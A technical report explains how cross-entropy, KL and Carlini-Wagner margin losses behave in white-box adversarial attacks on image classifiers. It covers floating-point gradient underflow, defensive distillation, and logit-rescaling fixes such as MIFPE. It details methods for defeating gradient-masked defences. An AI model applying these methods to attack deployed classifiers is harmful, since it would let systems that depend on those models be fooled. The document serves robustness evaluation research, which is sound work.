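# Cross-entropy, KL-divergence and Carlini-Wagner losses in white-box adversarial attacks

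## What does a white-box attack optimise?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually an image. For example, a network may correctly label a photograph of a cat, but label it "dog" after an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, and have published many papers on finding such inputs and training networks to resist them.

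In a white-box attack, the attacker can see everything inside the model. The attacker chooses a loss, which is a function that scores how badly the model is doing on the input, then uses calculus to compute how each pixel affects the loss and moves the pixels in the direction that increases it. Three losses are in common use. Cross-entropy is also used in ordinary training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's prediction on the altered image has drifted from its prediction on the original. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's loss is the gap between two of the model's class scores. The same model can appear more or less robust depending on which loss the attacker uses.

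### The classifier, the attacker and the budget

A classifier for $K$ classes takes an image $x$, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and returns $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax converts logits of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. It keeps the order of the classes, so the logits and the probabilities give the same prediction. Multiplying all the logits by ten would not change the prediction either, but it would push the top probability very close to 1.

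The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. NIST acknowledges that few real attackers have full knowledge, but studying the white-box case tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet. The attacks discussed here rely on knowledge of the network's parameters, which lets the attacker compute exact gradients.

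Without a limit on the perturbation $\delta$, the attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of a dog. The usual limit is a budget $\varepsilon$ on the size of $\delta$ in some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and $\ell_0$ counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remark that none of these perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. The norms are conventions, as are the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). An $\ell_\infty$ budget above 0.5 would make no sense, because the attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

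An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer $t$ that the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the best result; it takes less computation but is often less accurate. An attacker who would accept any error may still target particular classes, just to guide the search.

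Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The measured value can be too high but not too low, because every adversarial example an attack finds is real, but a weak attack may miss some. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty steps. The network was the same each time, so its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, and the experiment doesn't show how much lower it might be.

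The standard test today is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and it has the same limitation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the test alone can't distinguish the two. They also found that rankings depend heavily on the budget $\varepsilon$. When they varied it in the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

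### Why the attack needs a surrogate

An attacker wants the model to make an error, but gradient methods cannot maximise the error directly. The error equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary between classes, where the value jumps. The gradient at the original image therefore gives no direction in which to perturb it. For example, suppose the first class is the true one and a small perturbation moves the logits from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 1.5, 0). The model is now closer to a mistake, but the error is still 0.

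The attack therefore optimises a surrogate loss, a differentiable function used in place of the error. This report covers three such losses, given below for an input with true class $y$. The first two take the form used in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

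$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x+\delta)}$$

The cross-entropy (CE) loss is large when the true class has a low probability. The margin loss, or CW loss, compares the logit of the true class with the highest logit among the wrong classes, and is positive exactly when the model errs. The KL loss uses no label; it compares the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. It goes back to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), who proposed the training method TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They wrote the comparison with a general loss and gave cross-entropy between the two predictions as an example. For an attacker, maximising this cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising the KL divergence, because the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the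 clean prediction, which does not depend on the perturbation $\delta$.

On the small example above, the values are:

| | Clean logits (3, 1, 0) | Perturbed logits (2, 1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 0 |
| CE loss | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Margin loss | −2 | −0.5 |
| KL loss | 0 | 0.17 |

All three surrogates measure progress that the error does not, but maximising them is not equivalent to maximising the error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, note that ordinary training minimises a surrogate that is an upper bound on the error, so lowering the surrogate forces the error down. An attacker maximises the surrogate instead, and an upper bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

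A theorem in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It shows that the only losses whose worst case within a budget always ranks models in the same order as robust error are the error itself multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy and the margin loss both fail this condition. A surrogate that provides a gradient must therefore mismatch the error to some extent, and the size of the mismatch for each loss remains to be settled.

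### A fixed budget or the smallest perturbation

An attacker's aim can be written as an optimisation problem in two ways. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes both as approaches to a single problem with two conflicting goals, causing a confident mistake and keeping the perturbation small.

The first way fixes the budget and maximises the loss within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

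The standard method for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this setting climbs rather than descends. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Mądry and colleagues repeat the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The attack starts at a random point inside the budget. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to that limit, and in practice also clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, although 30 would be enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit. The random start matters because the loss has many local maxima, and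 an attacker can restart from a new point and keep the best result.

Taking the sign of the gradient has a geometric justification. Near the current point, the loss is roughly linear, with gradient $g$. Among all moves that change no pixel by more than $\alpha$, $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ increases a linear function most, because each pixel contributes most when it moves the full distance in the direction that increases the function. Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason, that the sign makes the step size simpler to choose.

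It also has a consequence that much of the later comparison rests on. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\mathrm{sign}(\lambda g) = \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

If two losses have gradients that point the same way, they therefore produce exactly the same step, even if one gradient is a million times smaller. The same holds for $\ell_2$ attacks that divide the gradient by its length. The steps differ only when a gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which happens with cross-entropy on very confident models.

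Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final cross-entropy values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would find much better maxima. This is good evidence about how high gradient-based methods can push the loss, but it doesn't show whether the inputs with the highest loss are the ones the model misclassifies. Croce and Hein later named cross-entropy, along with the fixed step size, as a reason why PGD sometimes overestimates robustness.

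The second way of posing the problem has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner start from that statement, observe that the condition "the model outputs class $t$" is too non-linear for existing solvers, and replace it with a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the condition holds. They then minimise a weighted sum:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta).$$

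Since $f$ falls as the attack succeeds, it takes the place of $-L$ in the earlier formula. The constant $c$ sets the weight of success relative to distance. The attack stays near the original image and fails if $c$ is too small, and it succeeds with a needlessly big perturbation if $c$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest $c$ that still yields an adversarial example is usually a good choice, and they search for it separately for each image. When they compared candidate functions, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

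Here the size of the gradient counts. Moving a short distance $h$ away from the original image costs $h$ in the first term and gains about $c\,\|\nabla f\|\,h$ in the second, so the move pays only if

$$\|\nabla f\| > \frac{1}{c}.$$

If the gradient is a thousand times smaller, $c$ must be a thousand times larger before the attack leaves its starting point. Carlini and Wagner square the distance $h$ in their $\ell_2$ attack, which lets the attack move at once, but it still depends on the size of the gradient because it stops where $2h = c\,\|\nabla f\|$. Optimisers that rescale their own steps, such as Adam, do not remove this dependence, because they adjust the overall pace but not the balance between the distance and loss terms.

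"Carlini-Wagner" can mean the whole minimum-distance attack or only its margin loss, which can be used without the rest of the attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss within a fixed budget, and most later comparisons of losses do the same. This design is fairer because it changes only the loss and keeps the search method constant.

PGD also serves as a component of training. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, one looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

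$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case perturbation is a valid direction for improving $\theta$. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES keeps this structure, with a KL loss in the inner problem.

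### What the loss controls

A loss sees the image only through the logits. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the pixels therefore splits into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top \nabla_z L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

The logit gradient $\nabla_z L$ has one entry per class. The Jacobian $J$ holds the gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels. On CIFAR-10 it has ten rows, each with 3,072 entries, one per colour value in the image, so each row can be viewed as a picture showing which pixel changes would raise that class's logit. The attack's direction is the sum of these ten rows, weighted by the entries of $\nabla_z L$. The loss affects the direction only through these weights.

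In a three-class problem where the first class is the true one, weights of (−1, 1, 0) make the attack lower the first logit and raise the second, ignoring the third. Weights of (−1, 0.6, 0.4) make it raise both wrong logits, with more weight on the second. Which set works better depends on the network, particularly on which class boundary is nearer. Scaling the second set down to (−0.001, 0.0006, 0.0004) gives the same sign step, so only the proportions among the weights matter for PGD. In the minimum-distance attack, their absolute size matters too.

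This split also separates two kinds of attack failure. The weights may all round to zero, or their proportions may direct the attack towards a class it cannot reach within the budget; a different loss can fix either problem. If the network's scores are flat or erratic around the image, the problem is in the Jacobian and affects every loss. The comparison between losses is exact only at a single point. Two losses with slightly different weights take slightly different first steps, so the Jacobian is then evaluated at a different position for each, and over twenty or a hundred steps the two attacks can end up far apart.

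## Why does the cross-entropy gradient vanish on confident models?

Cross-entropy weights the classes by the model's own probabilities. To see this, write the loss as $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and differentiate it with respect to one logit $z_i$. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$, and the term $-z_y$ contributes −1 if $i$ is the true class. So

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y],$$

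where the last symbol equals 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. In other words, the logit gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label. For the logits (3, 1, 0), with the first class true, it is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). The entries always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.999999, no entry is larger than 0.000001 in size.

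Putting these weights into the chain rule gives the pixel gradient, which Croce and Hein write in an equivalent form:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y.$$

The wrong-class probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, so that quantity comes out as a common factor:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_y)\Big[\sum_{i\neq y} q_i\,\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\Big], \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}}.$$

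The bracket is a weighted average of the wrong-class directions minus the true-class direction. The weights $q_i$ are a softmax over only the wrong classes, so they do not depend on the true-class logit. In the example, the factor is 0.156 and the two wrong classes have weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the true-class logit were 13 instead of 3, the factor would drop to 0.0000084, but the weights would not change.

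PGD with cross-entropy fails on confident models because of floating-point rounding. In exact arithmetic, confidence alone would not weaken the attack. A sign step ignores positive scaling of the gradient, so PGD would take the same step on a confident model as on a less confident one with the same Jacobian.

### What 32-bit arithmetic does to the gradient

Neural-network software usually stores each number in 32 bits, as roughly seven significant digits and an exponent. The exponent allows positive numbers as small as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything well below that underflows, or rounds to zero. The format is much coarser near 1, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. It can therefore store 0.000000002 accurately but rounds 0.999999998 to 1.

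Take the logits (4, 2, 1), again with the first class true, and multiply them by 1, 10 and 100. The prediction is the same each time. The computed logit gradient is not:

| Logits | Stored $p_y$ | True-class entry | Runner-up entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | 0.844 | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| (40, 20, 10) | 1 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| (400, 200, 100) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

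At the original scale, every term remains nonzero. The probabilities are the same as for (3, 1, 0), because adding a constant to all logits leaves softmax unchanged.

At ten times the scale, the true-class entry of the gradient should be −2.1 × 10⁻⁹, but it is computed as zero because $p_y$ has already rounded to 1 before 1 is subtracted from it. The wrong-class entries involve no such subtraction and keep their full accuracy, so a check for zero gradients would not catch the error. The sign step then moves every pixel by the full step size in the direction that raises the runner-up's logit, regardless of the effect on the true-class logit. If brightening a pixel raises both logits but raises the true-class logit faster, the attack still brightens it and moves the image away from the boundary.

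The true-class entry equals minus the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, so a program can avoid this particular error by computing the entry from that sum, which gives −2.1 × 10⁻⁹.

At a hundred times the scale, that trick no longer helps. The runner-up class has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number the format can hold. Every gradient entry is therefore zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, the image stays at its random starting point however many steps the attack takes.

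When one wrong class dominates, the true-class term disappears once the gap between the top two logits passes about 17. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that complete underflow occurs at a gap of 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. An attack that runs in 16 bits to save time can therefore lose its gradient on a model that causes no underflow in 32 bits.

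Croce and Hein point out that multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by a positive constant doesn't change its decision on any input. The rescaled network is therefore exactly as robust as the original, but it may appear far more robust when tested using PGD with cross-entropy.

### Defensive distillation

A defence from 2016 did something very close to this multiplication, as a side effect of its training method. Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains two networks of the same size in turn. The first network trains with a modified softmax that divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

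$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The first network's output probabilities then serve as soft labels for the second network. A soft label might describe a handwritten digit as 80% a seven and 20% a one. The second network trains on these labels at the same temperature as the first, but classifies new images at temperature 1. Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots in which adversarial examples lie.

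In early tests on MNIST, the attack Papernot and colleagues used succeeded 91% of the time at temperature 1, 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100.

Defensive distillation makes the logits larger because it uses a high softmax temperature only during training. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the logits have to grow about a hundredfold for training to push the true class's probability towards 1. At test time the division is removed and the large logits remain. Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by measuring the $L_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values). The mean was 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network (standard deviation 6.4) and 482 on a network distilled at temperature 100 (standard deviation 457). In their longer paper, they report that on most images the wrong-class probabilities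 and the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Larger logits could also explain why attack success fell steadily as the temperature rose, which had looked like a defence getting stronger.

Carlini and Wagner undid the scaling by modifying Papernot's attack, which alters a few pixels at a time, to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax. They also made two smaller changes to how the attack picks pixels, so the division alone does not explain the improvement. Against the distilled network, the modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, whereas the unmodified attack succeeded on 0.45%. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded on only 86% of images and had to change more pixels, so distillation added no measurable protection against it.

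The longer paper reports that one of the earliest attacks, which used the standard optimiser L-BFGS to minimise cross-entropy towards a target class, stopped without making progress on distilled networks. Dividing the logits by $T$ fixed this.

The formula derived above does not predict this failure. For a target class $t$, the attack lowers $-\log p_t$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the probability vector minus a one-hot vector for $t$. If the model is sure of the true class, the entries are close to +1 for the true class and −1 for the target, which is as large as they can be. Carlini and Wagner trace the failure to the gradient of the softmax output, which was zero almost everywhere. A program that computes $p_t$ first and then takes its logarithm has to backpropagate through that zero gradient. Current libraries can compute the logarithm of the softmax in a single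 operation, which fixes the targeted attack but not the untargeted one, because the untargeted gradient really is tiny.

The fast gradient sign attack, which takes one large step, also had zero gradients on distilled networks, but dividing the logits by $T$ did not make it work. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. It was already a weak targeted attack, reaching a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time on their ordinary MNIST network. Still, its failure shows that restoring the gradient does not guarantee a successful attack.

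Skipping the softmax can also make an attack fail. Papernot's attack originally used the raw logits, which avoids underflow, but it still failed on distilled networks because it gave every logit equal importance. If changing a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack would not change that pixel, even though the least likely class had no chance of winning. Larger logits made such mistakes worse. The softmax would have given that class almost no weight, which is a reason to keep the softmax and fix the scale of the logits.

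### A defence with logit gaps in the thousands

Distillation inflates the logits by a known factor. In a later defence nothing fixes their scale at all. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, train a classifier by moving its decision boundary directly. For a class $j$ they define $F^j$ as the logit of $j$ minus the highest other logit, so the boundary $S^j$ is the set of inputs where $F^j = 0$. The training loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

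$$\lambda \max\{0,\ \varepsilon - \mathrm{sign}(F^{y}(x))\; d(x, S^{y})\},$$

where $d$ is a distance from the image to the boundary, measured in pixel values, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the network classifies the image correctly, the loss pushes the boundary out until it is at least $\varepsilon$ away. If not, it pulls the boundary towards the image. To make this trainable, Atzmon and colleagues locate a point on the boundary and then add one fixed linear layer to the network, which expresses the position of that point as a function of the network's parameters.

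Multiplying every logit by a thousand does not change the sign of $F$, the decision boundary or the loss. The training objective, which does not include cross-entropy, therefore does not favor small logits over huge ones, whereas cross-entropy training at least ties logits to probabilities.

Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the top two logits for several CIFAR-10 defences. The gaps ran from about 2 to 10 for a TRADES model, but into the thousands for the model of Atzmon and colleagues, with some near 25,000. Underflow starts at a gap of 103, so most of the latter model's test images belong in the bottom row of the table above.

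To demonstrate the problem, Croce and Hein divided this model's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, using 1,000 test images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had almost no effect. Rescaling alone lowered the measured robust accuracy to a much more realistic level. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change the model's decisions, so its true robustness was the same in all four runs.

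Their full results contain another sign of the same fault. They ran PGD on cross-entropy with three step sizes, from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget, each with and without momentum. They also ran Auto-PGD, their variant, which adjusts the step size automatically. All seven attacks, with five restarts each, reported a robust accuracy of 78.94%. On most models in their comparison, the step size shifts the result by at least a few tenths of a point. But a zero gradient produces no movement at any step size, so on this model the attacks were probably doing little more than testing the random starting points. The network that Atzmon and colleagues trained on MNIST behaved similarly. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left its accuracy at 99.10%, against 99.35% on clean images, while AutoAttack cut it to 90.85%.

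*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for the same defence, listed there as "Neural level sets". The citation for that name is the 2019 paper of Atzmon and colleagues, and both the architecture (ResNet-18) and the clean accuracy (81.30%) match Croce and Hein's entry. After 100 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy. Switching to the margin loss, which uses the logits without a softmax, lowered it by 39 percentage points to 40.07%. AutoAttack brings it to 39.77%, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench; Croce and Hein had measured 40.22% with AutoAttack in 2020.

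The masked gradient did not mislead Atzmon and colleagues, at least on CIFAR-10. According to Croce and Hein, Atzmon and colleagues originally reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, within about three points of the AutoAttack result. Re-testing the model with ordinary PGD would have given a figure nearly twice as high.

### Rescaling the logits before cross-entropy

Dividing the logits by a constant works if the attacker picks a suitable constant. The temperature is the obvious choice for a distilled network, but other models may have no obvious choice, and the right constant can differ from image to image.

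Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, show that ordinary defences have this sensitivity too. They multiplied the logits of a TRADES model by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and its accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy changed markedly. The last layer of a network computes each logit from a feature vector and a weight vector for that class, and their attack replaces the logit with the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine lies between −1 and 1 and does not change when the last layer is rescaled. However, a logit also depends on the length of the weight vector and on a bias term, so the class with the highest cosine may not be the class the network predicts. In that case, the attack targets a slightly different classifier.

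Yu and Xu's remedy, published in 2023, keeps the logits and chooses the scale separately for each image. They call it MIFPE, for minimising the impact of floating-point errors. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. The loss is

$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T}{\Delta}\,z,\ y\right), \qquad T = 1.$$

After the rescaling, the top two logits are exactly 1 apart. The logits (4, 2, 1), (40, 20, 10) and (400, 200, 100) all become (2, 1, 0.5), with probabilities of 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. All three versions of the network therefore give the same sign step, and nothing comes close to underflow.

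The program has to treat $\Delta$ as a constant when it differentiates, even though $\Delta$ depends on the image. If the derivative passed through $\Delta$, the gap between the top two rescaled logits would be 1 by construction and no perturbation could shrink it. The attack could then raise the loss only by bringing the third and lower classes relatively closer. One way to do that is to widen the gap between the true class and the runner-up, the opposite of what the attacker wants.

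MIFPE almost completely corrects the failure of cross-entropy on the model of Atzmon and colleagues. Yu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 40.15% under MIFPE, compared with 79.12% under plain cross-entropy and 40.07% under the margin loss. Since MIFPE differs from cross-entropy only by a scale factor on the logits, the scale of the logits caused nearly all of cross-entropy's 39-point overestimate of robust accuracy. Cross-entropy is therefore about as effective as the margin loss on this network once the logits are rescaled to limit floating-point error.

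### The error bound behind T-MIFPE

Yu and Xu chose $T = 1$ by experiment. They scaled the logits so that the gap equalled $T$, computed the gradient in 16-bit arithmetic for a two-class problem, and measured the gradient's relative error. The error was 100% when $T$ was above the underflow threshold and much smaller below it, with a minimum near $T = 1$ and a rise as $T$ approached zero. When they held $T$ fixed throughout a 100-step attack on a TRADES model, the attack was also strongest near $T = 1$.

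The 2025 paper tries to derive the best value. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, sort the logits as $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$, let $c = t/\Delta$ be the scale factor, and let $p^c$ be the softmax of the scaled logits. Yu and colleagues rearrange the gradient as a sum over neighbouring gaps:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(cz, y) = c\,(1-p^c_{(1)})\,\nabla_x\big(z_{(2)}-z_{(1)}\big) + c\,(1-p^c_{(1)}-p^c_{(2)})\,\nabla_x\big(z_{(3)}-z_{(2)}\big) + \dots$$

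The leading term contains the gradient of the gap that the attack has to close, so they bound the relative error of that term:

$$\delta(t) \le \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\big|\,c\,(1-p^c_{(1)})\,\nabla_x(z_{(2)}-z_{(1)})\,\big|}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error that truncation can cause, which they set at $2^{-10}$, $2^{-23}$ or $2^{-52}$ for 16, 32 or 64 bits. The gradient of the gap does not depend on $t$. The bound is therefore smallest where $g(t) = c\,(1-p^c_{(1)})$ is largest. Raising $t$ increases $c$ but also pushes the top probability towards 1, so $g$ has a peak in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives

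$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\,B\,(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})\,e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}.$$

This equation has to be solved numerically because $B$ and $S$ themselves contain $t$. Yu and colleagues overlook this dependence when they call the function they set to zero linear in $t$. The solution is about 1.28 with two classes, about 1.23 for the logits (4, 2, 1) or any multiple of them, and about 2.10 when nine wrong classes tie for second place.

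The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, replaces $T = 1$ with $t^*$ and recomputes $t^*$ before every step because the logits change with the image. Once an untargeted attack has succeeded, the relevant coefficient rises with $t$ and has no peak, so T-MIFPE scales the logits up to the point where the true class's probability would underflow and keeps $t$ at 1 or above. Yu and colleagues derived similar rules for targeted attacks but tested only untargeted ones.

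The bound describes the worst case in a single step and considers only the leading term. A more serious limitation is that it assumes the absolute error can be equally large whatever the size of the number. But short of underflow, a small floating-point number usually has a proportionally small error. For example, the runner-up's entry of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ in the row for (40, 20, 10) above is accurate to about seven digits. The assumption does fit the true-class entry, because the computer calculates it by subtracting 1 from a number close to 1. The bound therefore describes this source of error but exaggerates the others.

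Yu and Xu also make the broader claim that rounding weakens cross-entropy attacks on models whose logits never underflow, but their own experiments count against it. They repeated the fixed-$T$ attack on the TRADES model in 16, 32 and 64 bits. The point of complete failure moved as expected, but the curves otherwise had much the same shape, and the robust accuracy under plain PGD hardly changed. They conclude that extra precision is not a practical fix, but a simpler reading is that rounding was not weakening the attack. With a gap of 10 and a gap gradient of size 1, the bound allows a relative error of about 0.3% in 32 bits and 5 × 10⁻¹² in 64 bits, so an attack weakened by rounding in 32 bits should improve visibly in 64.

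They also followed images on which cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the true class's lead shrank within a few steps and then stayed just above zero. They attributed this to rounding errors that grow as $T$ approaches zero. But in their error measurements, $T$ became small because they shrank the scale factor $c$. In an ordinary attack, $c$ stays at 1 and the gap itself closes, so $1-p_y$ rises to at least one half at the boundary and the gradient is far from vanishing. Rescaling also changes the weights $q_i$ on the wrong classes, and therefore the step direction, which is a more plausible reason for MIFPE's advantage on such models.

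The exact choice of $t$ matters little. With two classes, the bound at $t = 1$ is only about 3.5% above its minimum. On the model of Atzmon and colleagues, T-MIFPE reduced robust accuracy to 40.12%, compared with 40.15% for MIFPE. In 2023, Yu and Xu had measured 40.06% on the same model using MIFPE with a different step-size schedule.

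## What does the Carlini-Wagner margin loss change?

The margin loss compares two logits directly, without the softmax, so its gradient does not shrink when the model is confident. Carlini and Wagner chose it for a different kind of attack from those where it is mostly used today, and their main argument for it does not fully apply to today's attacks.

### The attack and the loss

The original attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network output a chosen class $t$. Its $\ell_2$ version solves

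$$\min_w\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1),$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of $x'$ lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$. The optimiser can therefore search over $w$ without constraints and never produce an invalid image. The function $f$ is a targeted margin, equal to the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It falls to zero when these two logits are equal.

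The parameter $\kappa$ sets how far past the tie the attack continues. With $\kappa = 0$ it stops at the tie, and with $\kappa = 20$ it continues until the target leads by 20. Carlini and Wagner used 0 for their main attacks. They recommend larger values for making confident adversarial examples, which they used to test whether examples made on one network also fool another.

"PGD with the CW loss" usually drops $\kappa$ and the fixed target, and maximizes the untargeted margin $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$. While the model classifies the input correctly, the true class has the highest logit, so the targeted margin for class $t$ is $z_y - z_t$. This is smallest for the runner-up class, where it equals the untargeted margin with its sign reversed. PGD on the untargeted margin is therefore a targeted attack on whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and the target can change at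 every step.

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the original attack is even less like PGD. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent on $\|\delta\|_\infty$ works badly because the norm penalises only the most heavily changed pixel. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, gradient descent shrinks one change while the other grows, then does the reverse. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every pixel change above a threshold $\tau$, and lowered $\tau$ by 10% each time all the changes were below it. PGD doesn't need this penalty because its projection keeps every change within the budget.

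### Seven objectives on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner chose their $f$ by comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST instances, searching for the best $c$ separately each time. They report that the candidates ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation and, in brackets, the share of attacks that succeeded. All results use the tanh substitution.

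| Objective | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy towards the target | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$: margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$: smoothed version of $f_2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$: shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| $f_5$: minus the log of twice the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
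| $f_6$: margin between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7$: smoothed version of $f_6$ | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The descriptions of $f_1$ and $f_5$ are reconstructions, because the printed formulas appear to contain sign errors. Minimising the printed $f_1$ would lower the target's probability, and the printed $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

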